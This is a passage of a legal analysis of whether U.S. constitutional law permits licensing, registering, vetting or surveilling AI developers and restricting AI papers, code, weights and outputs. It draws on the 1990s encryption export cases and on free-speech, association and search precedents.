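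Courts require fewer safeguards when a permit doesn't depend on what people say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could make people get permits for large events in its parks without meeting all of *Freedman*'s requirements, though it still needed adequate standards and effective court review. An AI licensing system would be easier to defend if officials considered only matters such as the security of a data center, and not the ideas in a model or paper.

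### Karn's diskette

Karn could export a book of encryption programs but not a disk holding the same programs. The U.S. Department of State told him that it controlled the disk "because it is a product that can perform cryptographic functions". In the department's view, it was regulating the export of a working tool, not the ideas the tool expressed.

In March 1996 Judge Richey accepted this argument. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the diskette's source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read. He applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a protester's conviction for burning his draft card. Under this test, known as intermediate scrutiny, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than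 necessary. Richey found that the government was concerned with what foreigners could do with the software, and he would not second-guess its judgment of the danger.

The exemption for the book helped the government's case, because Karn could still publish his ideas in print. It also made the restriction look rather pointless, since a foreign reader could type in the code from the book.

Karn appealed, but President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. The court sent the case back for reconsideration under the new system. It neither endorsed nor overturned Richey's ruling on free speech, so his ruling binds no other court.

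### Bernstein's Snuffle program

Bernstein had a better case than Karn because his program was plainly part of an argument. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length string from which it is impractical to recover the message. Programmers use these functions to check that nobody has altered a file. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle to show how.

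Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. Mark and Scher wrongly describe Snuffle as a program for finding security flaws in other software, and so miss what made Bernstein's claim strong.

The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to export the source code, an academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that had replaced them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein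 v. U.S. Department of Justice*, her order protected anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Bernstein's program. She suspended the order two weeks later while the government appealed.

On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, the judges first had to decide whether encryption source code was expression. The majority compared it with the equations that mathematicians use and the graphs that economists draw. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist, had given the court the example of finding a square root. One can guess an answer, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat until the answer is close enough. Abelson wrote the same method as a few lines of code, in which another programmer can see exactly what to do at each step.

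The government replied that source code differed from a recipe or a manual because it could control a computer directly. The majority answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the string of ones and zeros that the machine follows. The majority also thought the government's argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and that would not entitle officials to license speech.

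The majority then compared the Commerce rules with the requirements for a licensing scheme.

| Requirement | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| A clear standard for refusing a license | Exports had to be "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" |
| A short, fixed deadline | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, then no limit; internal appeals "within a reasonable time" |
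| Prompt review by a court | None |
| The government must go to court and prove its case | The majority did not need to decide whether this applied |

The vague standard and the lack of deadlines and court review were enough for Bernstein to win. The government could have argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country, but did not. The majority called its holding narrow. It said that much software is not expressive, and it did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code.

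Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that scholars sometimes use encryption code to explain ideas, but argued that most people want it only to keep their messages secret. He would have let Bernstein claim that the rules violated his own rights as a scholar, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, saw merit in Nelson's point about what the code does.

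On September 30, 1999, the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case and withdrew the earlier opinion in Bernstein's favor (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The larger panel never ruled on the merits. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case went back to Patel. In his 2002 *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Bernstein still argued that the revised rules were too broad, too vague and a prior restraint. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against him.

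The 1999 opinion is therefore a well-reasoned argument but does not bind courts, even in California. The 2002 ruling on park permits weakens it further. The 1999 majority applied the *Freedman* safeguards without deciding whether the rules targeted content, so the government could now argue that a content-neutral scheme does not need all of them.

### What Junger won

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department ruled that four of his five programs were subject to its export rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but he needed one to export an electronic copy containing the controlled code.

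The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998. According to Internet Library, the judge thought people usually exported encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code also performs a function.

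The ruling was only a partial win for Junger, though some accounts treat it as an outright one. The Sixth Circuit also said that judges should consider what code does when they decide how far the government can regulate it, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would actually reduce it. The court could not tell from the evidence whether the encryption rules met this test. Since the Commerce Department had just amended the rules, the court told the trial judge to consider whether Junger could challenge the new version.

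*Junger* is still the firmest of the three precedents because no court has withdrawn or overturned it. It binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that federal courts split on challenges to the controls.

### Corley and the limits on working code

A copyright case gave the government a better answer to the argument that code is speech. In 1999 Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eight film studios sued under a 1998 law against distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies.

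The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what DeCSS did, not what a programmer might learn by reading it. Someone with no interest in the code could use the program to unlock a film in moments. Nelson reasoned similarly in *Bernstein*, but he was deciding whether the rules were open to a broad challenge, while the New York court was deciding how much protection the code received.

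*Corley* is a better precedent for a law against releasing AI software with specified dangerous functions than for an agency that approves releases case by case. Congress had defined the banned tools in a statute, and a judge applied the definition after hearing both sides. No official could grant or refuse permission on grounds as vague as the national interest, so the decision does not justify the kind of licensing that Bernstein challenged.

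### AI papers and lectures

A paper about a new way to train AI would have the strongest protection, since it explains an idea to other people and does nothing by itself. If the government banned its publication, a court would probably apply the Pentagon Papers test. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same test to a system that classified private AI research. They doubt that a general fear of future AI would meet it, because the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do but had no comparable evidence for AI when they wrote in 2025.

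The government would have a stronger case for restricting publication of the encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026. A paper with a working attack on the encryption that banks use could cause serious damage within days. But Anthropic and OpenAI said they saw no immediate threat to the public from their findings, so it would be hard to prove that publishing them would cause immediate harm. Courts would be more likely to allow a short delay in publishing a specific attack than a ban on the whole subject.

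Mark and Scher suggest that research at a company might receive less protection than academic work. This seems doubtful for scientific papers, because the lower standard for "commercial speech" mainly concerns advertising, and a paper is not advertising just because a company funded it. A company can still forbid its own employees to publish, since the First Amendment limits only the government.

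That makes the NSA's informal requests harder to classify. If a company freely agrees to keep a result secret, its researchers have no obvious constitutional claim. If officials threaten the company, the researchers may have one. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship even though the commission could not ban a book itself. An AI company would need evidence that a request from the NSA carried a similar threat.

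The 1981 distinction between a lecturer and a business partner would help with deemed exports. A professor who explains a training method to a class that includes foreign students resembles the lecturer. An AI company that sends engineers to help a foreign firm build a controlled system resembles the company in *Edler*. A private briefing for a foreign colleague in the same laboratory falls between the two.

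### Training code

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects the programs that developers write to train and run models, because most are in Python, which programmers read easily, and researchers share them so that others can check exactly what they did.

*Junger* and *Corley* suggest that a court would judge a rule against publishing such code by the government's reason for it. If officials objected to the method the code explained, they would be restricting ideas. If they objected to what the code let people do, they could argue for intermediate scrutiny, but they would have to show a real danger. That would be hard for ordinary training code, which can produce a medical model or a weapons model depending on the data, and easier for a program that automatically breaks into computers.

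A company that runs code for months to train a model with 10²⁶ operations is operating industrial equipment, and requiring a license for that activity does not stop anyone from publishing or discussing the code. In *Bernstein*, the majority contrasted the encryption rules with building permits, which seldom affect speech, though officials could conceivably misuse them against a newspaper that needed a new printing plant. Licenses for large training runs and data centers look more like building permits, so ControlAI's training and compute licenses would face less constitutional risk than a rule requiring permission to publish. Licensing individual researchers raises separate questions.

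### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because nobody discusses trillions of weights individually, as programmers do with the lines of an algorithm they have written. They see weights as instructions for a machine and compare them with object code. They are wrong, however, that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. The court left that question open because Snuffle involved no object code and the court had no evidence on whether cryptographers used object code to communicate.

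Their comparison is still reasonable. Snuffle took up less than four pages, and a trained reader could follow all of it. A model with a trillion weights, printed at 5,000 numbers to a page, would fill 200 million pages, and nobody could learn how the model works by reading them in order.

There are also some good arguments for protecting weights as speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can test their claims, find flaws and study what happens inside the model. The Ninth Circuit majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile and test it. The Supreme Court has also protected information that few people would call an essay or an argument. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records showing which drugs doctors prescribed, and said that creating and sharing information is speech.

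Another argument for protecting weights is that people use models to write, translate and make pictures, so a ban on weights could resemble a ban on printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. Mark and Scher acknowledge the related objection that the parts of a language model that make it work can't be separated from the parts that let it produce language.

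These arguments are stronger for some releases than others. A university that publishes weights with a paper so that readers can check its results is using them much as Bernstein used Snuffle, while a company that sends weights to a customer's data center is mainly delivering a product. Scientists can learn a lot from the weights in either case, but that doesn't make the weights speech, since scientists can also learn a lot from a rock. A court would have to ask whether the person releasing the weights was communicating something through them.

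In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle*, law professor Kyle Langvardt gives a reason to be wary of broader claims. He examined cryptocurrency companies' arguments that the First Amendment exempted them from ordinary financial regulation, and judged those arguments "weak to frivolous". He argues that governments can still regulate what people do with the companies' products, even though software runs them. Langvardt writes about finance rather than AI, and his criticism applies more to a company selling access to a model than to a scientist publishing one. Still, it shows that if "code is speech" covered everything a program does, almost any modern business could claim a similar exemption, because almost all of them run on code.

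Even a ruling that weights are speech would not settle whether the government could restrict them. A court following *Corley* could decide that a rule targeted what the weights do, and apply intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher warn that some AI safety rules might face a harder test, strict scrutiny, because they depend on the content of text. Regulators might, for example, check whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon before approving it. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly designed to serve it.

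For that situation, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit an American group from training designated terrorist organizations to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court did not require proof that an attack was imminent, because even peaceful help could free resources for violence. Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous open-weight model could help terrorists in a similar way.

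But *Holder* concerned help given directly to particular organizations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. Someone who posts weights publicly is not working with the people who download them. The Justice Department drew much the same distinction in 1981 between a company with a foreign partner and a lecturer with an audience. *Holder* would therefore be a stronger precedent for banning the supply of weights to a named hostile group than for requiring a license for every public release.

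The Biden administration's 2025 export rule avoided this problem by exempting open-weight models. It covered private transfers of weights, where the argument that they are speech is weakest.

### Models that people use online

Someone who uses a model over the Internet receives its answers but not its weights, so the constitutional question is mainly about those answers. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that a person creates with a model, just as it protects text written with any other tool. They do not think the model has rights of its own. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has cited people's right to receive information as another reason to protect AI output. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that the output is not protected speech because no person is communicating when a model generates it.

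In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. The case, a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, was still at an early stage. The judge did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

The answer affects the legal objections to the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. If access to a model is an ordinary service, the letter was an export control, and the main dispute is whether Congress authorized it. If access involves protected speech, the letter required a license for millions of conversations without stating what Anthropic had to prove to get one. Current export law also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual form of court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim, as Karn did. The Ninth Circuit majority found similar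 defects in the encryption rules.

A judge might not have to decide the constitutional question. Courts often read a law narrowly if a broader reading could violate the Constitution, and Langvardt complains that even weak free-speech claims can help companies in this way. In the case of the letter, a judge already had reason to doubt that the export law covered remote use. That doubt and the free-speech claim together could have led the judge to rule against Commerce without deciding whether a model's answers are speech.

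Mark and Scher believe Congress could write a licensing law for AI models that would survive a legal challenge, even if the First Amendment applied. The law would need clear grounds for refusal, quick decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Quick decisions may be the hardest requirement to meet, since testing a new model for dangerous abilities can take weeks.

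## May the government license, register or watch the developers themselves?

The government can require a license for many kinds of technical work, and it can make companies report what they are doing. It has much less power to make people ask permission, or give their names, before they discuss a subject. AI development involves both technical work and discussion, so a licensing rule could be lawful when applied to a training run on thousands of chips but not when applied to a paper about that run.

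### Occupational licenses

A state can require a license to enter an occupation if the conditions have "a rational connection with the applicant's fitness or capacity to practice" it. Governments rarely lose under this test. If AI engineers only operated computers, a state could probably require them to pass an exam before working.

Occupations that consist mostly of speech are harder to license. Christopher Lowe ran a company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as an investment adviser. After courts convicted him of several offenses, including misappropriating a client's money, the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any adviser. He kept publishing investment newsletters, one of which had as many as 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC asked a court to stop him.

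In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the majority read the law as not covering newsletters that give everyone the same advice. It therefore did not have to decide whether the First Amendment protected him. Justice Byron White, writing for himself and two others, did decide that question. He thought the government could license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and uses judgment on that client's behalf. Without this personal connection, he wrote, a license becomes a restraint on publishing. He reasoned that Congress could otherwise declare that editorial writers owe a special duty to their readers, and then forbid "unqualified" writers to publish.

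White's test gives different results for different AI developers. A researcher who posts a paper for anyone to read is in Lowe's position. The hobbyist whose online service suggests diabetes treatments is closer to a doctor, because the service would advise particular patients. An engineer at a frontier company usually has no clients, so a state would have to defend a licensing requirement as a rule about operating dangerous equipment.

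Some appeals courts later developed White's reasoning into a category called "professional speech", which governments could regulate more freely. The Supreme Court rejected the category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about statements that California required pregnancy clinics to make. The Court left governments two main ways to regulate professionals' speech without meeting the strictest test. They can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech, and they can regulate conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally.

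The Court explained the second of these in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment. The justices held, eight to one, that the law restricted her speech based on its viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to resist one.

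Under *Chiles*, a restriction on speech is incidental in two situations. In the first, the speech, such as an offer to sell contraband, is closely tied to conduct that is separately illegal. In the second, the government restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as when a ban on outdoor fires also stops someone from burning a flag.

Bloomberg Government's commentary *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision dramatically reduces the power of governments and professions to limit what their members say. That concern is fair for rules on professional advice, but the decision affects licensing itself much less. Chiles already had a license and did not challenge the requirement to have one, and the Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor,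 added that a law restricting what counselors discuss without favoring one view would raise "a different and more difficult question".

A state could therefore still have a good case for testing whether AI engineers know how to secure a model, but it would have a very poor case for letting its licensing board punish engineers for saying that AI might cause human extinction or that it will not.

### Maps and traffic lights

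Mapping is closer to AI work than counseling is. North Carolina told Michael Jones, a drone pilot, that he needed a surveyor's license to sell certain aerial maps. He had posted a notice on his website that the maps were no substitute for a proper survey. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously ruled against him after the trial judge found that the licensing system mainly regulated conduct, according to the Free Speech Center's *Drone pilot can't offer mapping without N.C. surveyor's license, court says*.

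The Fifth Circuit had been more receptive to Vizaline, a company whose software drew property boundaries on satellite images. The Free Speech Center reports that a lower court had treated Mississippi's licensing laws as essentially immune from First Amendment review, and that the appeals court disagreed.

The Institute for Justice's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to hear Jones's case, arguing that three appeals courts were using three different tests to decide when a licensing law regulates speech. The institute, the law firm representing Jones, challenges such laws and so had a reason to stress the disagreement. On April 20, 2026, three weeks after *Chiles*, the Court declined to hear the case and a similar one from California, as Suderman (2026) reported for the firm. Jones then petitioned for a rehearing, relying heavily on *Chiles*, according to MG+M's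 *Drones, Maps, and the First Amendment*. The refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling, but it left the ruling in place as a useful precedent for any state that wants to license people who build AI products for paying customers.

Publishing a technical idea is different from selling a technical service. A court brief by the Institute for Justice (2025) described how Mats Järlström worked out a better formula for timing traffic signals and sent it to officials and the public. Oregon's engineering board fined him for practicing engineering without a license. He sued, and the state later conceded that it had violated his rights. A professor who discovers a cheaper way to train AI would have much the same defense if a state required a license to explain it.

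New York's licensing bill has problems of both kinds. States can demand good character from lawyers, so the bill's test of "character and general fitness" is not unlawful in itself. But White warned that refusing a license because of an applicant's beliefs or past political statements could violate the First Amendment, and a test of an AI developer's "ethics" would make it easy for an official to do that. The bill also treats code-hosting websites as operators, which extends a law about running software to publishing.

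### Registration before speaking

Registration sounds milder than licensing, but the Supreme Court has refused to let a state require it before a speech.

In 1943 Texas required paid union organizers to get a card from the state before recruiting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Automobile Workers, came to speak to oil workers near Houston, and a judge ordered him not to recruit anyone without a card. He gave his speech and invited the audience to join a union, for which he was sentenced to three days in jail and a $100 fine. Texas argued that it asked only for basic information, such as his name and his union. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the punishment by five votes to four, holding that the state could not make someone register before giving a public speech in support of a lawful movement.

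Texas could require registration for other activities, such as collecting money. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which White later relied on, that a state can stop an unlicensed person from practicing medicine but cannot make it a crime to urge people to follow or reject "any school of medical thought".

Registration is sometimes lawful even when it covers speech. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to register and report their spending, but read it narrowly to cover direct contact with members of Congress. In *Lowe*, White also accepted that the SEC could require reports from investment publishers, because reporting would not stop them from publishing.

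A duty to report large training runs would be easier to defend than any of these laws because it concerns the use of industrial equipment. President Biden imposed one by executive order in 2023 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A law requiring every AI researcher to register before giving a talk or posting a paper would resemble the Texas law. The New York bill is also harder to defend because it lets the state refuse an application to register.

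### Lists of names

A register also tells the government who belongs to a group. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that the association could keep its list private, because people may be afraid to join a group if officials can learn that they belong.

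The modern test comes from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but the state hardly ever used the donor lists to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential lists online. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It applied "exacting scrutiny", under which the demand for names must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it.

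The justices strengthened these protections in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, for information about its donors. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that the lower courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no court had yet forced it to hand anything over. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. According to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026), the Court reasoned that demands for donor information discourage people from associating even when only officials will see the names. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) notes that the group was injured as soon as the attorney general issued the subpoena. The group could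 therefore sue before anyone enforced it.

An AI company would have trouble using these decisions to challenge a rule requiring it to list the employees who can copy its model weights. Employees do not join a cause by taking a job, and companies already report their names to the tax authorities. A demand for the membership list of an academic society, or of a campaign for or against AI regulation, would be much closer to Alabama's demand.

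The size of the list matters too. A government that collected the names of the 70,000 or so people who attend the leading AI conferences, to keep track of a few hundred important researchers, would gather far more information than it used, as California did. California also disclosed information by accident, and a similar leak of the names of people with access to model weights would be very useful to foreign spies.

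### What people give up for a clearance

Frank Snepp joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about it without its approval. In 1977 he published a book about the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. In the lawsuit that followed, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless ordered him to give the government all his profits from the book. Six justices joined the ruling, which the Court issued without oral argument.

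The Court ruled against Snepp mainly because he had voluntarily signed the agreement and because his job, which gave him access to secret sources and methods, put him in a position of trust. He had to submit his manuscript even though it revealed no secrets, because a former officer may not realize that a harmless-looking detail could expose someone. The Court added in a footnote that the CIA could have placed reasonable limits on its employees even without a written agreement. Lower courts still follow the decision. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the review system was too vague and too slow.

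*Snepp* would apply fairly easily to an AI researcher who accepts a clearance to see government secrets, such as the NSA's classified test for advanced hacking abilities. If the researcher signed an agreement like Snepp's, officials could review the researcher's related writing for life, even after the researcher changed companies.

Snepp's case is a poor fit for a researcher who uses a company's own model and money to discover a weakness in encryption. Snepp received secrets in return for his promise. Under the clearance rule that the NSA is reportedly considering, this researcher would have to make a similar promise just to continue work that was lawful before. The rule would in effect require a license to do research. If it also covered publication, it would raise the same objections as the prior restraint in *Bernstein*.

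The government could try to get consent through contracts instead. A company that wants government business can agree to secrecy for a joint project, and its employees can decide whether to work on it. But the government cannot use such a deal to control everything its partners say. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money for AIDS programs. Congress could decide what the money paid for, but the condition also affected what the groups said outside the funded programs. The NSA might face the same objection if a contract for one project required a researcher to submit every future paper on cryptography.

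People in private companies can also lose their careers when they lose a clearance. William Greene, an engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, lost his in the 1950s because of statements from informants he could not question, and the company then had no use for him. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized such a procedure. Requiring clearances at companies with no government contract would be a much larger step, and courts would probably look for clear permission from Congress. If Congress gave it, an engineer who lost a clearance would have little chance of persuading a judge to reconsider the decision itself. The Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should normally leave the assessment of risk to the executive branch.

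Background checks that don't involve a security clearance are easier to defend, at least on government property. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 scientists, engineers and other employees of the California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA, objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended inquiries sent to their references. They all worked at the laboratory. The justices unanimously allowed the checks, partly because the government was managing its own facility and had to keep the answers private. A rule for every AI company could not rely on the government's role as manager, though officials could still argue that people with access to dangerous models need background checks.

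### Searches and workplace monitoring

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable government searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect the search to turn up evidence.

The government long argued that people lose this protection when they give information to a company. The Supreme Court limited that argument again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia had a warrant requiring Google to provide data on phones within 150 meters of a credit union. The Court held that obtaining a person's phone location records is a search, even when the records cover a short time and come from a service the person chose to turn on. It compared these records with the emails and documents people keep on a company's servers. It did not decide whether the warrant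 was valid.

Tracking AI researchers through their phones, as the stricter version of MIRI's treaty might involve, would therefore be a search under the Fourth Amendment. A judge could not easily approve it for someone who had only worked on a topic while it was legal, because that is not evidence of a crime. Foreign researchers abroad have much less protection, because the amendment generally does not cover them.

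The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can generally read what its employees do on its own systems and choose to share it. But a company that monitors staff because a license requires it may count as acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated private railroads this way when federal rules required them to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents. The Court still allowed the tests without warrants or suspicion of a particular worker, because an impaired crew member could cause great harm before anyone noticed.

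The same reasoning could support a rule requiring companies to log every attempt to copy model weights. The harm could be severe and irreversible, and the employees would know about the logs. A rule requiring companies to read engineers' private messages or search their home computers would be far more intrusive and less closely connected to the danger.

Inspectors' powers would also need limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. A law that let inspectors demand an AI company's staff records or access logs should give the company a similar chance for review.

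### Why people who fear surveillance often cannot sue

Someone who brings a federal lawsuit must have standing, which means showing an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People who suspect the government is secretly watching them often cannot show this.

In the late 1960s the Army collected information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings. A group of activists sued, arguing that the program discouraged people from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four because they had not shown any specific harm beyond their own fear.

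*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made such cases harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each one. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people whom the government was likely to target, and some had flown overseas to talk in person. By another vote of five to four, the Court held that they could not sue because they had not shown that interception of their own messages was "certainly impending". The Court did not count the cost of the flights, because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money out of fear.

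A few months later Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could prove that the order affected it. In 2015 a federal appeals court let its case proceed and found that Congress had never authorized the program.

This leaves AI researchers with more legal protection against open demands than against secret monitoring. A research group that received a subpoena for its members' names could go to court at once under the *First Choice* ruling. If an intelligence agency secretly recorded the same people's contacts, a court would probably dismiss their suit unless someone had leaked evidence of the monitoring or prosecutors had used the records against them. The dismissal would not mean the monitoring was lawful. Congress could reduce the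 problem by requiring agencies to notify the people they monitor, or by giving an independent body the power to inspect the program without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Designs that courts are more likely to accept

Courts would probably uphold one version of each kind of control and strike down another. The table lists the controls in rough order of legal risk, starting with the lowest.

| Measure | Easier to defend | Harder to defend | Main obstacle to the harder version |
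|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Companies report large training runs | Researchers register before speaking or publishing | *Thomas v. Collins* |
| Monitoring | Companies log access to model weights and tell their staff | The government tracks researchers' phones without warrants | *Chatrie*, if the researchers can show standing |
| Vetting | Checks on people who can copy model weights | Questions about beliefs, or lists of everyone in the field | *NAACP v. Alabama* and *Bonta* |
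| Licensing | A company needs a license for a large training run or data center | A person needs a license to write or teach about AI | White's opinion in *Lowe*, and *Bernstein*'s reasoning |
| Clearance | People accept one in return for government secrets | Anyone studying a subject at private expense needs one | The limits of *Snepp* |

The easier versions regulate what people do with large computers and valuable files, and they affect few people outside the companies concerned. A law is also safer if it licenses the company rather than individual engineers. The company can then assign the work to suitable staff, and engineers do not need the state's permission to have a career.

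Smith points out that a government could require a license only when a company releases a model, but make it depend on how safely the company trained it. That would mean less paperwork than licensing every stage, but the government would be deciding at the point where a developer has the best free-speech claim, especially if the developer wants to publish the weights. Requiring a license for training avoids most of that problem.

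Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law for any such system, because courts expect clear authority when an agency takes on a major new power. They consider due process a minor legal risk for model approvals, but advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Due process matters more for individuals. If the state revokes an engineer's license, the engineer loses a livelihood and would normally be entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

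The safest designs would cover an engineer at a frontier company but not a professor whose method cuts the cost of training by two-thirds. This gap is serious, and it is why MIRI's team wants to restrict research. A government that wanted to stop the professor would have to control what one person learns and tells others, and the Constitution gives it the least room to do that.

### Outside the United States

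European governments have more freedom to regulate speech. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes including national security, and judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. The Convention also expressly permits states to license broadcasters. The European Union already requires companies to notify the European Commission when they use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model.

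Secret surveillance is easier to challenge in Europe. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a magazine editor complained about a system that gave the Russian security service direct access to mobile phone networks. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls, but the European Court of Human Rights let him proceed because the system could affect any phone user and Russian law offered no effective remedy. He won the case. In China the constitution promises freedom of speech, but courts cannot strike down a law for violating it, so an AI researcher there could not bring a case like Lowe's or Thomas's.

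## Did the controls stop strong encryption from spreading, and would AI controls hold better?

People who wanted strong encryption could get it despite export controls. PGP, the best-known free encryption program, spread abroad soon after its release, and by 1999 companies in 35 other countries were making encryption products. The controls did keep strong encryption out of much of the ordinary software of the 1990s. AI controls could hold better in some respects, because frontier models need expensive chips and developers can keep the weights secret. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so controls would probably delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly.

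### How PGP spread

The programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. He recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001) that he missed five mortgage payments while working on it in the first half of 1991. In early June he gave the first version to two friends to put online. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used worldwide. Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups, and to bulletin boards around the United States.

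Zimmermann had asked Goen to mark the Usenet posting "US only". He thought the label controlled where the message went, but it was only advice and had little effect.

He planned to leave the program alone for a while and go back to paid work, but volunteers from around the world offered to help, and he organized them into a team. They released version 2.0 in September 1992, for several kinds of computer and in about ten foreign languages. A later version, 2.3a, came out in New Zealand, but American law still forbade people to export it from the United States without a license.

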